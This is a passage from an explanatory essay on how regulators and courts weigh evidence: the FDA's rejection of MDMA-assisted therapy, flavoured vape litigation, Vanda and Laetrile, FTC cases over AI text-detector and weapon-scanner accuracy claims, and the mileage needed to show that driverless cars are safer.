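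The most serious allegations concerned the therapists. In 2019 MAPS acknowledged that a therapist in a small earlier trial in Canada had begun a sexual relationship with a participant after her MDMA sessions. Within days of the FDA's refusal in 2024, the journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers that used data from that site. Researchers had known about unethical conduct there but had neither told the journal nor removed the data. Lykos said a correction would have been enough. The retracted papers drew on the earlier, smaller trials, so the figures in the table do not depend on them, but the retractions give a reason to doubt how openly the sponsor reported problems.

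### An outside assessment and an advisory vote

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a nonprofit, assesses new treatments for insurers and others who pay for them, but it cannot approve or block a drug. In 2024 it rated the evidence on MDMA-assisted therapy as insufficient, meaning it could not tell whether the treatment did more good than harm. Besides functional unblinding, it cited reports that therapists had encouraged favourable accounts from participants and discouraged unfavourable ones. ICER could talk to participants and critics, but it had no right to enter a trial site or demand records, so it could not confirm or refute these reports. The FDA had that right, which is how it learned of the unreported adverse events.

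On 4 June 2024 the FDA's advisory committee voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show MDMA to be effective for PTSD, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug*. Lykos objected that the panel had too few specialists and had strayed beyond the scientific material it was given. The panel was harsher than the FDA's own staff, who had called both trials positive and the improvement clinically meaningful, but warned that the unblinding made the size of the effect hard to interpret.

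### The refusal letter and the replies

Two months later the agency refused the application. The FDA (2025) kept its refusal letter private for a year and then published it along with 88 others. It gave three grounds:

- the safety data were unreliable, because staff had not recorded favourable effects and inspectors had found other events missing;
- Lykos had not shown that the benefit lasted beyond 18 weeks;
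- the high rate of prior MDMA use, together with many rejections before formal screening, suggested that the participants were not typical patients and had expected to benefit.

The FDA raised unblinding, which had dominated the public argument, only under its third reason for refusal. It said explicitly that the role of psychotherapy was not a reason. Misconduct was not a reason either, although the agency cited complaints about the conduct of the trials when it recommended an independent audit of all the records, including recordings of the treatment sessions. It thought a new randomised trial with monthly, blinded follow-up would be the most efficient way forward.

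Lykos asked the agency to reconsider rather than going to court. Amy Emerson, its chief executive, said that another trial would take several years and that existing data, or studies after approval, could answer many of the agency's requests. Clinical Trials Arena reported that the company saw a "very low" chance that unblinding could adequately explain the effect. The rough calculation above gives this argument some support against the claim that MDMA has no effect, but the argument is weaker against the complaint that nobody knows how large the effect is. Within a week of the refusal, Lykos announced that it would cut about 75% of its staff.

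Doblin accused the FDA of changing its requirements. In BioSpace's *With Lykos MDMA Rejection Letter Out*, he said that durability had never been a condition of approval and that the agency had not reviewed an amendment in which Lykos answered the panel's concerns. His complaint is fair about the placebo, since the FDA had accepted that design despite its flaws. The record favours the agency on abuse-related events and durability. It had asked for data on such events in 2017, and in September 2022, more than a year before the application, it had warned that the follow-up study might not establish durability.

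Veterans' groups had campaigned for approval, and about 80 members of Congress wrote in support shortly before the decision. They argued that patients needed the drug, as did MAPS (2025), which said the refusal delayed a potentially life-saving treatment for 13 million Americans. Need is a good reason to accept more uncertainty about a drug's benefit, but a weaker reason to accept missing safety records, because patients and doctors would want those records even more if the drug came into wide use.

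Researchers also objected more generally that if the FDA insisted on a strict blind, no psychedelic could pass, however well it worked, and the test would measure how noticeable a drug is. Scientific American's *FDA’s Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts* pointed out that functional unblinding is common in drug trials, and the FDA's own staff had called MDMA studies "nearly impossible to blind". (Trials of therapy chatbots face a similar difficulty.) The objection is correct about test design, but the FDA did not ask for a perfect blind in its letter. It asked Lykos to enrol few or no former users, to measure participants' expectations at the start and their guesses about their treatment at the end, and to consider a low-dose control group. Those steps would narrow the range of plausible values for *b* without anyone having to fool the participants.

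### The second application

Lykos, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, has applied again. MAPS (2026), which no longer has an active role in the company's drug programme, responded on 10 August 2026 to a press report of the resubmission and said the new application did not include a new phase 3 trial. The main evidence of effectiveness is therefore still the two trials that the FDA judged insufficient in 2024.

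Existing data can answer some of the letter's objections better than others. An audit of the session recordings could recover some of the effects that staff failed to write down. The company could also compare MDMA with placebo among the roughly 60% of participants who had never used the drug, but a comparison chosen after the fact is weaker evidence, and most of these participants would notice the drug's effects too. Reanalysis cannot supply data from regular follow-up visits that never took place. The FDA wrote in 2024 that it would not start a new review for a partial response.

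The agency has become more receptive since then. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Fast-Tracks Psychedelic Therapies for Depression, PTSD, and Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) reported that in April 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up psychedelic treatments, and the FDA gave priority vouchers to psilocybin for depression and methylone for PTSD. The FDA's commissioner left that spring, and several companies have since reapplied for approval of recently refused drugs, none of them psychedelics, according to BioSpace's *Saol boards FDA’s resubmission boat, armed with new survival data*. In July the agency issued final guidance on running psychedelic trials.

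A rival application may show sooner what evidence the FDA will accept for a drug when trial participants can tell they have taken it. Compass Pathways has completed its submission for psilocybin in treatment-resistant depression, based on two successful phase 3 trials and an earlier trial, with more than 1,000 participants in all. The standard review of a resubmission with new data takes six months. If the FDA accepted the MDMA application for such a review in August, a decision on MDMA would be due in early 2027.

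## Flavoured e-cigarettes: what a court asks when a rejected applicant sues

When the FDA refused to approve MDMA, Lykos asked it to reconsider. Two sellers of flavoured nicotine liquid, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, instead went to court after the FDA refused their applications in 2021. They argued that the agency had demanded different evidence from what it had told applicants they needed. Their case reached the Supreme Court as *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (Triton's formal name). In April 2025 the court ruled on the agency's conduct but did not decide whether the liquids did more good than harm.

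### A claim about the whole population

An e-cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine into an aerosol that the user inhales. Nothing burns, so the user avoids some of the chemicals in cigarette smoke. A heavy smoker who switches completely will probably be better off, but a fifteen-year-old who would otherwise have used nothing picks up a nicotine habit. Whether selling the product protects health depends on how many smokers switch to it and how many young people like this start using it.

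Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs FDA permission to sell a new tobacco product, a category that has included e-cigarettes since 2016. The agency must refuse unless the company shows that sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". This test covers the whole population, including smokers who would quit and non-users who would start.

Few teenagers like tobacco-flavoured vapes, so the FDA uses these as the comparison for every other flavour. Judge Wilson (2026), in *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, a later case about menthol, describes the reasoning. Other flavours attract more young people, so they protect public health only if they also help more adult smokers to switch or quit. The parties call this the comparative-efficacy standard. As a formula, which the FDA itself does not use, it looks like this:

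(extra smokers who quit) × (benefit to each) > (extra young people who start) × (harm to each)

Suppose a mango vape leads 1,000 more smokers to quit and 4,000 more teenagers to start than a tobacco-flavoured vape would. It passes only if the benefit to each smoker who quits is more than four times the harm to each teenager who starts. The Act gives no such ratio and leaves the judgement to the FDA. But if the mango vape gets no more smokers to quit than the tobacco-flavoured one, there is no added benefit to weigh and the ratio doesn't matter. Showing that the liquid is less toxic than cigarette smoke won't help, because tobacco-flavoured vapes already offer that advantage.

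### What the FDA had told applicants

When the FDA began regulating e-cigarettes, thousands were already on sale. It let them stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, which were eventually due in September 2020. According to the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the agency suggested in its guidance that applicants would probably not need new long-term studies, and recommended evidence comparing their products' health risks with those of products already on the market. The FDA also told companies that their marketing plans, their proposals for keeping vapes away from young people, would be "critical".

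In 2021 the FDA refused Triton's and Vapetasia's applications to sell liquids with names such as "Rainbow Road" and "Jimmy the Juice Peachy Strawberry". It said that such flavours attracted young people and that it had found no evidence that they benefited adult smokers. It had not considered the companies' marketing plans. An internal memo from that year, since rescinded, had led to a review form that recorded only whether an application contained a randomised trial or a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time.

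### From "switcheroo" to a unanimous reversal

US courts usually review a federal agency's decision under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Judges ask whether the decision had a rational basis, whether the agency explained it, and whether the agency dealt fairly with people who had relied on its earlier policy. They do not reweigh the scientific evidence. A company that wins normally gets its application reconsidered by the agency, not permission to sell.

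A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, first ruled for the FDA. In January 2024 the full court reversed that result. The Fifth Circuit (2024) accused the agency of "regulatory switcheroos" and rejected its argument that any mistake had been harmless. Other appeals courts had sided with the FDA in similar cases, so the Supreme Court took up the dispute.

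All nine justices voted to throw out the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion applied a test in two steps, which Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, sets out. The court first asks whether the agency really changed its position. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it knew this, gave good reasons, and took account of serious reliance on the old policy. The new policy need not be better than the old one. The companies alleged four changes:

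| Subject | The companies' complaint | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | The FDA said it did not require long or randomised studies, then refused applications for lacking them | No change of position |
| Comparison | The FDA let applicants choose the products to compare, then insisted on tobacco-flavoured vapes | No change of position |
| Type of device | The FDA had given priority to action against flavoured cartridges, then refused flavoured products of every type | No change of position |
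| Marketing plans | The FDA called the plans critical, then ignored them | Sent back to the Fifth Circuit |

On the marketing plans, the FDA did not contest the finding that it had changed its position, but argued that the change made no difference because it had since read very similar plans from other manufacturers and refused them too. The companies replied that an error is harmless only if the law would have required a refusal anyway. The justices accepted neither position in full and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider. They gave it little guidance on how to do so, according to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025). The later refusals are useful evidence of what the FDA would have done, but the same agency made them, in some cases while it had an interest in showing that the plans didn't matter.

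### Was the notice fair?

The companies' best argument is that they learned too late what evidence the FDA wanted. A study that follows smokers for months has to begin long before a filing deadline, and a small company that reads that it probably won't need one will spend its money elsewhere. When the FDA refused the applications for lack of strong evidence that flavours helped smokers switch, the deadline had passed, and the agency gave the companies no chance to supply that evidence. The FDA also relied on general surveys of young people to establish the risk of flavours, but in NicQuid's case it rejected surveys of adults partly because they did not cover the company's own products. That looks uneven, although any system that puts the burden of proof on the seller will be somewhat uneven.

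Alito gave this complaint some support, writing that the FDA's "voluminous and discursive documents" showed an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance". Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed with that description in a short separate opinion. Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that, in Sotomayor's view, the agency had reasonably left manufacturers some flexibility about the form of their evidence but had never suggested that they could omit the proof the Act requires.

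That is also the agency's best reply. Telling applicants that they would probably not need a long-term study is not the same as telling them that anything less would be enough. Any applicant who had read the Act knew they had to show a net benefit across smokers and non-smokers, and it is hard to see how a company could show that for a fruit flavour without asking what the flavour adds. Alito also wrote that the Act leaves it to the FDA to decide which scientific evidence is sufficient.

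The reply is convincing about the comparison but less so about the kind of study. The guidance could have specified that in a sentence or two and prevented years of litigation. Even if the companies didn't get fair notice, they would be entitled only to another chance to produce evidence that the flavours help smokers quit.

### What has happened since

In June 2025 Triton and Vapetasia asked the full Fifth Circuit to hear the two remaining issues, according to *E-Liquid Companies Prepare New FDA Challenge After Partial High Court Loss* (Mealey's, 2025). The first was the effect of the FDA ignoring their marketing plans. The second was whether the FDA should have made its comparison requirement a formal rule, which means publishing a draft and answering public comments. The Supreme Court had expressly declined to decide the second issue.

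Other companies have made the same argument, with conflicting results. In June 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel upheld the refusal of VDX's menthol vapes. Wilson's opinion treats the comparison as a flexible way of applying the public-health test. It contrasts this with a true product standard, such as the ban on strawberry cigarettes, which applies regardless of the evidence a company submits. The panel did not decide whether general administrative law required public comment.

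Eight weeks later a different panel of the same court held that it did. In the NicQuid case, which concerned menthol, tobacco-flavoured and nicotine-free products, it set aside the FDA's refusals because the agency had adopted a binding rule without public comment. The FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products and authorised only 45 vapes of any flavour, out of more than six million submitted. Those totals make it hard to believe that the FDA decided each case without a general rule, although one application can cover many products and most applicants may have lacked the evidence. The court told the agency to rethink the rule, adopt it again after public comment, or find another lawful course. It took no position on whether the comparison was scientifically sound.

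The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached the opposite result at about the same time. Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (2026) reports that the court found the FDA had properly adopted and applied the comparison. A company's prospects therefore depend partly on where it can sue. Suing can also help a company before the case is decided. The Fifth Circuit, for example, suspended the FDA's refusal of NicQuid's products while the case was pending.

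The FDA has also changed its position. In May 2026 it authorised mango and blueberry vapes from a company called Glas, the first it had authorised in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. The device works only when paired with the phone of a user who has proved their age with a government ID. If this lock keeps out nearly all young people, a flavour needs only a small benefit for adults to outweigh the remaining risk to the young.

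Glas had not shown that its fruit flavours had even a small advantage over its tobacco flavours in helping smokers quit. National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes Glas Flavored ENDS Products, Opening an Age-Gating Pathway for Flavors* (2026) describes Glas's trial of 400 smokers who had no intention of quitting. After three months, 13% of those given the fruit flavours had stopped smoking, compared with 21% given Glas's tobacco flavours. If the trial's four groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the fruit flavours runs from about 18 points worse to 2 points better. The fruit flavours outperformed a rival's tobacco-flavoured vape that the FDA had already authorised. The case for authorisation therefore depends heavily on whether the age lock works as well in daily use as it did in testing.

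Politics also played a part. AP's *FDA announces its first OK of fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults* (2026) reports that the authorisation followed months of industry appeals to President Trump, who had promised during his campaign to "save" vaping. It adds that most teenagers who vape use unauthorised fruit and candy flavours, which are illegal but easy to buy. Premarket review protects few people if shops sell the refused products anyway. Companies are also fighting in court over a federal policy that lets some vapes onto the market without full authorisation. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that the maker of one flavoured brand wants to defend the policy because its products might otherwise be taken off the market.

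### Vanda: a company that wanted a hearing

Triton and Vapetasia had little evidence of benefit and complained about the instructions, whereas Vanda Pharmaceuticals had trial results and complained that the FDA would not give it a hearing. Vanda already sold tasimelteon (Hetlioz) for a sleep disorder and applied to sell it for jet lag as well. By 2024 the application had been pending for almost 2,000 days. A federal court ordered the FDA either to decide it or to hold a hearing, and the agency refused the application without holding one.

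On 15 August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Vanda. Judge Garcia (2025) wrote for the court that the FDA's refusal to hold a hearing "was arbitrary and capricious". Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) explains that the FDA may not deny a hearing when a fact that matters to the outcome is genuinely in dispute. Vanda's jet lag trials had produced statistically significant improvements, and the court called the FDA's treatment of the company's evidence "cursory", according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda touts 'landmark' win over FDA in yearslong dispute*.

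The judges sent the case back rather than approving the drug. The two sides then agreed to settle several disputes, and the FDA promised an expedited new review of the jet lag application. The ruling should help other companies whose trials succeeded but who disagree with the FDA about what the results mean. It should help an applicant with no good trials much less, because that applicant has no similar factual dispute to bring to a hearing.

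### Laetrile: patients who wanted an exemption

In the 1970s, a group of cancer patients went further and asked the courts to exempt dying people from the proof requirement altogether. They wanted Laetrile, which is derived from apricot kernels and which some 70,000 Americans had reportedly tried by 1978. A federal appeals court agreed with them, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" mean nothing to someone who will soon die of cancer whatever they take.

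In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that "safe" and "effective" still have meaning for dying patients. A drug is effective for them if it does what its sellers promise, such as prolonging life or reducing pain, and unsafe if its possible benefit does not offset its potential to injure or kill. Doctors often cannot tell in advance which patients treatment could still help, so a patient who chose Laetrile might miss a treatment that worked. Marshall also cited earlier supposed cancer cures, including coloured floodlamps and a paste of glycerine and Limburger cheese, as a warning of what sellers would offer if the law made an exception.

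The court was interpreting a statute, which Congress could change. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses take unapproved drugs, but only drugs that have completed a first human trial.

Researchers tested Laetrile in a clinical trial soon after the ruling. The National Cancer Institute had asked doctors across the country for cases in which it had worked. It received 93, and a panel of experts found six in which tumours had shrunk or disappeared. That was weak evidence given how many people had used Laetrile, but the institute considered it enough to justify a trial. Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues gave 178 patients Laetrile together with the diet, enzymes and vitamins that its supporters recommended, and reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1982. Most of the patients were in good general condition, and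 a third had never had chemotherapy, so supporters could not easily object that the researchers had picked hopeless cases.

Of the 175 patients who could be assessed, one had a tumour that shrank enough to count as a response, and it grew again after about ten weeks. Cancer had progressed in 54% of patients by the end of the three-week intravenous course, and in every patient seven months later. About a fifth said their symptoms had eased at some point, which helps explain the testimonials. The trial had no control group, so it could not measure a small effect on survival. But advanced tumours seldom shrink by themselves, and one response in 175 puts the 95% upper limit on the response rate at about 2.7%. Several patients developed symptoms of cyanide poisoning or had blood cyanide levels near the lethal range, which is a serious harm even to someone with only months to live.

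## AI text detectors and weapon scanners: claims made in advertising

Workado sold a tool for spotting AI-written text, and Evolv Technologies sold AI weapon scanners to schools. Neither company needed permission to sell its product, unlike Laetrile's sellers, who needed the FDA's. The FTC acted against both companies after the sales, under its rule requiring companies to substantiate their claims.

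### What a seller must know before it advertises

In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC justifies the rule by arguing that an objective claim implies the seller has good grounds for it, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller without grounds therefore deceives customers even if the claim later turns out to be true.

How much evidence a seller needs depends on the product and the type of claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A seller that advertises a particular kind of proof, as in "tests prove," must have that proof. The seller must also be able to support whatever else a reasonable buyer would take the advertisement to mean. If a company advertises 98% accuracy without qualification, buyers will expect roughly that accuracy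 on their own material.

The FTC sometimes considers evidence that a company gathered after its advertisement ran when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, interpreting tests the company already had, or setting the scope of an order. But a company can't escape liability by running its first test after it receives a letter from the FTC.

### Workado: a true figure for the wrong text

Until June 2024, Workado, then called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some versions. It sold the tool mainly to marketers, students and other writers, and for about a year it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

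According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's detector used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on machine-generated academic text. The students trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Their page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists an accuracy of 98.2% on such abstracts, so Workado's figure was about right for research abstracts.

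The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results, while Workado ran no tests of its own. The model's best accuracy on that text was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

When it announced the case, the FTC called the 53% an accuracy rate, and one of its officials said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But accuracy counts correct answers on human and AI text together, and 53.2% is only the share of AI text that the detector caught. If that figure and the 74.5% overall accuracy come from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the detector must have been right about 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human text, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of it. Missing nearly half of the AI text was particularly bad for Workado's customers, because many of them pasted in AI-written copy to see whether it would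 pass as human, and the tool would often have given them false reassurance.

Workado stretched the students' result in other directions too. The model had learned from ChatGPT's output alone, but the advertisements also named GPT-4, Claude and Bard. They described training on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, which the FTC alleged had never taken place. (The same thesis had in fact produced another detector trained partly on Wikipedia introductions, but Workado used the academic one.)

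Workado could have honestly claimed that its detector was "98% accurate on research abstracts", though few marketers would have wanted so narrow a claim. To make a broader claim, it needed to test the detector on the kind of text its customers submitted. With 500 samples, a measured accuracy of 98% would have had a margin of error of just over one percentage point. The FTC considers the cost of evidence among other factors, and this test would have cost little.

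### The order against Workado

The FTC finalized its settlement with Workado on 21 August 2025. The *Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about how well any of its AI-detection products works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The order lasts 20 years and covers detection of images as well as text. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must file four annual compliance reports.

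The record-keeping rules address the mismatch between the test and the advertisement. Workado must keep documents showing where its test data came from, how it kept training data out of the test, and why the test data suit the product's expected uses. If the company had tried to write that last explanation in 2022, it would probably have noticed that it could not justify its choice of test data.

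Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools for independent testing. The agency declined, replying that the requirement to hold evidence already dealt with the problem. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had also described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include this requirement, although one sentence still refers to a provision on public statements. The order therefore gives customers no right to see the evidence, and any check depends on FTC staff asking for it.

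Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the settlement had no monetary component, so Workado paid no penalties or refunds for its original claim. Each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

### Evolv: every weapon and no false alarms

Evolv's claims were more directly about safety. Its Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects carried by people walking through it. The FTC said the company advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items in pockets and bags, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners when the FTC sued in November 2024.

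The first two promises conflict because the operator of a scanner has to choose how weapon-like an object must be before the alarm sounds. A more sensitive setting catches more knives but also flags more laptops and water bottles. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's main charge as being that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and that at higher settings its false positive rate reached as much as 50%, which removed much of its advantage over a metal detector.

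In the FTC's main example, the scanners at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the people scanned, staff at a school of 1,000 pupils would have to check about 500 every morning. In 2023 Evolv offered schools a more sensitive setting but warned that it would still miss some knives and might require more staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand.

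One missed knife disproves the claim that the scanners detect "all weapons", but it is weak evidence about how often they miss weapons or whether metal detectors would do better.

Evolv had a test report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, and called the centre "fully independent". In its second charge, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove unfavourable information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences, and disclosed none of this. A sponsor may reasonably help plan a test, as Ritchie did with his batteries, but in his case the Bureau's staff published the results he disliked.

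Evolv weakened its slogans while the FTC was investigating. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, found that the company promised "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" two months later and "safer zones" by November 2023. "Weapons-free" means that no weapons get through, so a single missed weapon refutes the claim. "Safer" means an improvement, but the slogan gives no baseline, so a critic has little to test.

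### What the subway pilot measured

In the summer of 2024, New York City tried Evolv's scanners in its subway. Mayor Eric Adams had promised to publish the results. The police did so in October, two months after the pilot ended and after repeated requests from City & State (2024). In a four-sentence statement, they reported 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms.

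If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms in all:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of scans gave a false alarm? | 118 ÷ 2,749 | 4.3% |
| What share of alarms were false? | 118 ÷ 130 | 90.8% |
| What share of alarms were real? | 12 ÷ 130 | 9.2% |

The police gave the false positive rate as 4.29%. An essay published by Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, gave it as 90%. Both sums are right, but they answer different questions. A rider with nothing to hide had about a 4% chance of setting off an alarm, while an officer who heard one had about a 9% chance of finding a knife. (The FTC's 50% for the school is presumably a share of the people scanned. If it were a share of alarms, the school would have been doing much better than the subway.)

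The share of alarms that are real depends on both the scanner and how many people carry weapons. Police found a knife in about one scan in 229. If half as many riders had carried knives, the same scanners would have given about six real alarms and still 118 false ones, so fewer than 5% of alarms would have been real. A school where few people carry weapons would probably see an even lower share. The 9% figure may also overstate the scanners' accuracy, because the police gave few details about the knives, according to ArcaMax, so outsiders can't tell how many posed a threat.

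The figures do not show how many weapons the scanners missed. The detection rate is the number of weapons found divided by the number carried through the scanners, and the police published only the first number. They reported no searches of the people behind the roughly 2,600 scans that set off no alarm. The detection rate would be 100% if those people carried no knives, 50% if they carried 12, and 10% if they carried 108.

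New York's subway pilot of AI weapons scanners found no guns, and the Legal Aid Society called it "objectively a failure". That is fair if the aim was to take guns off the subway during the pilot. But the result doesn't show that the scanners can't detect guns, because there may have been none to detect. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the police did not disclose how many riders refused a search, and anyone carrying a gun had a strong reason to refuse.

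To measure missed weapons, testers have to carry known weapons through the scanner, ideally without the operators knowing who has them. In a 2021 test at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio, Evolv's scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives 58% of the time, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*. If the subway scanners detected knives at the same rate, they would have missed about nine in addition to the 12 they found. That is only a rough guess, since the knives and the settings may have differed.

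The pilot also did not test Evolv's claims about metal detectors. The police reported no comparison with one, and they left out how long each scan took and how many officers the machines needed. A buyer would want those figures to check promises about speed and labour.

### What the settlement left undecided

A federal court entered the Evolv settlement on 5 December 2024. The settlement, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results without competent and reliable evidence. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

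Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could also cancel them, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Excluding schools that had already used the scanners for a month makes some sense, because they had evidence of their own. But the 15-scanner limit excluded the biggest buyers whether or not they had tested the scanners.

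The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could release schools from future payments, even though schools that cancelled would get back nothing they had already paid. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the FTC could not obtain money for past violations under the section of the law it was using against Evolv. Holyoak (2024) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that releasing schools from future payments amounted to a refund and exceeded the agency's powers. Ferguson disagreed because the order affected only future conduct, though he thought it was "on the very edge" of those powers.

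Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with the FTC's charge that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. But the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law to file a complaint, and no judge weighed the evidence against Evolv. The settlement does not establish how many weapons Express misses at each setting, or whether it works better than a metal detector. Evolv may keep selling Express, and the order sets no minimum detection rate.

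Premarket review would have required Evolv to supply such figures before any school bought a scanner. Instead, the FTC sued the company two years after the stabbing. The agency announced its case against Workado about ten months after the 98% claim was removed.

### How far a change of policy reaches

In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generates customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the ban. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the reversal as the first action under that instruction.

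The reversal has limited bearing on substantiation, because the FTC had accused Rytr of giving other people the means to post fake reviews, not of exaggerating what its software could do. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners found that the complaint did not allege that anyone had published such a review, or that Rytr knew of any deception. Ferguson, by then the chairman, had made similar objections when he voted against the case in 2024, so the new policy gave him a chance to act on a view he already held. The commissioners added that they would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. The new leadership had also approved the final Workado order a month after the plan came out. Still, the instruction covers every FTC order, including those against Workado and Evolv, and a future commission could read "unduly burden"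 more broadly.

The FTC has kept bringing cases over AI claims. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with Growth Cave, which had said its software would automate "nearly 100%" of setting up and running an online course. The FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand. A case against Air AI was still pending in February. An investigator can check a claim like Growth Cave's by using the software for an afternoon, but measuring how many knives a scanner misses takes a planned test with real knives. The FTC required Evolv to run such a test only if it wants to advertise a detection rate.

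## Driverless cars: how many miles show that they are safer

Outsiders could not work out how many weapons Evolv's scanners missed, because the police counted only the ones they found. Car crashes are easier to count, since they leave damage and usually lead to a report. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a company's cars must drive an enormous distance before a low number of deaths is strong evidence that they are safer.

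### The distance needed

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the US. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three gives the number of miles without a death that would show, with 95% confidence, a rate no worse than the human one:

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

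Human drivers would average three deaths over about 275 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have only about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

Showing a modest improvement takes far more miles, because the tester has to tell two similar numbers apart. If driverless cars are 20% safer, human drivers would average about 54 deaths over 5 billion miles and driverless cars about 43. A count that averages 43 typically varies by about 6.6 (its square root) in either direction, and for 95% confidence the tester needs a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 11. The expected gap just reaches that size at 5 billion miles. Even then the test would succeed only about half the time, since the actual count is roughly as likely to land above 43 as below it. Kalra and Paddock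 calculate that an 80% chance of success would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement were only 5%.

It takes fewer miles to show an improvement in injuries than in deaths because injuries are more common. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before offering them to the public. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since built up the miles mostly by carrying passengers, so other road users were exposed to its cars while it was still gathering evidence.

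### Waymo's count

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

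Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which makes the human rate comparable to Waymo's, since the company counts only its own cars' miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The researchers raise the figure for injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them are never reported to police. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.

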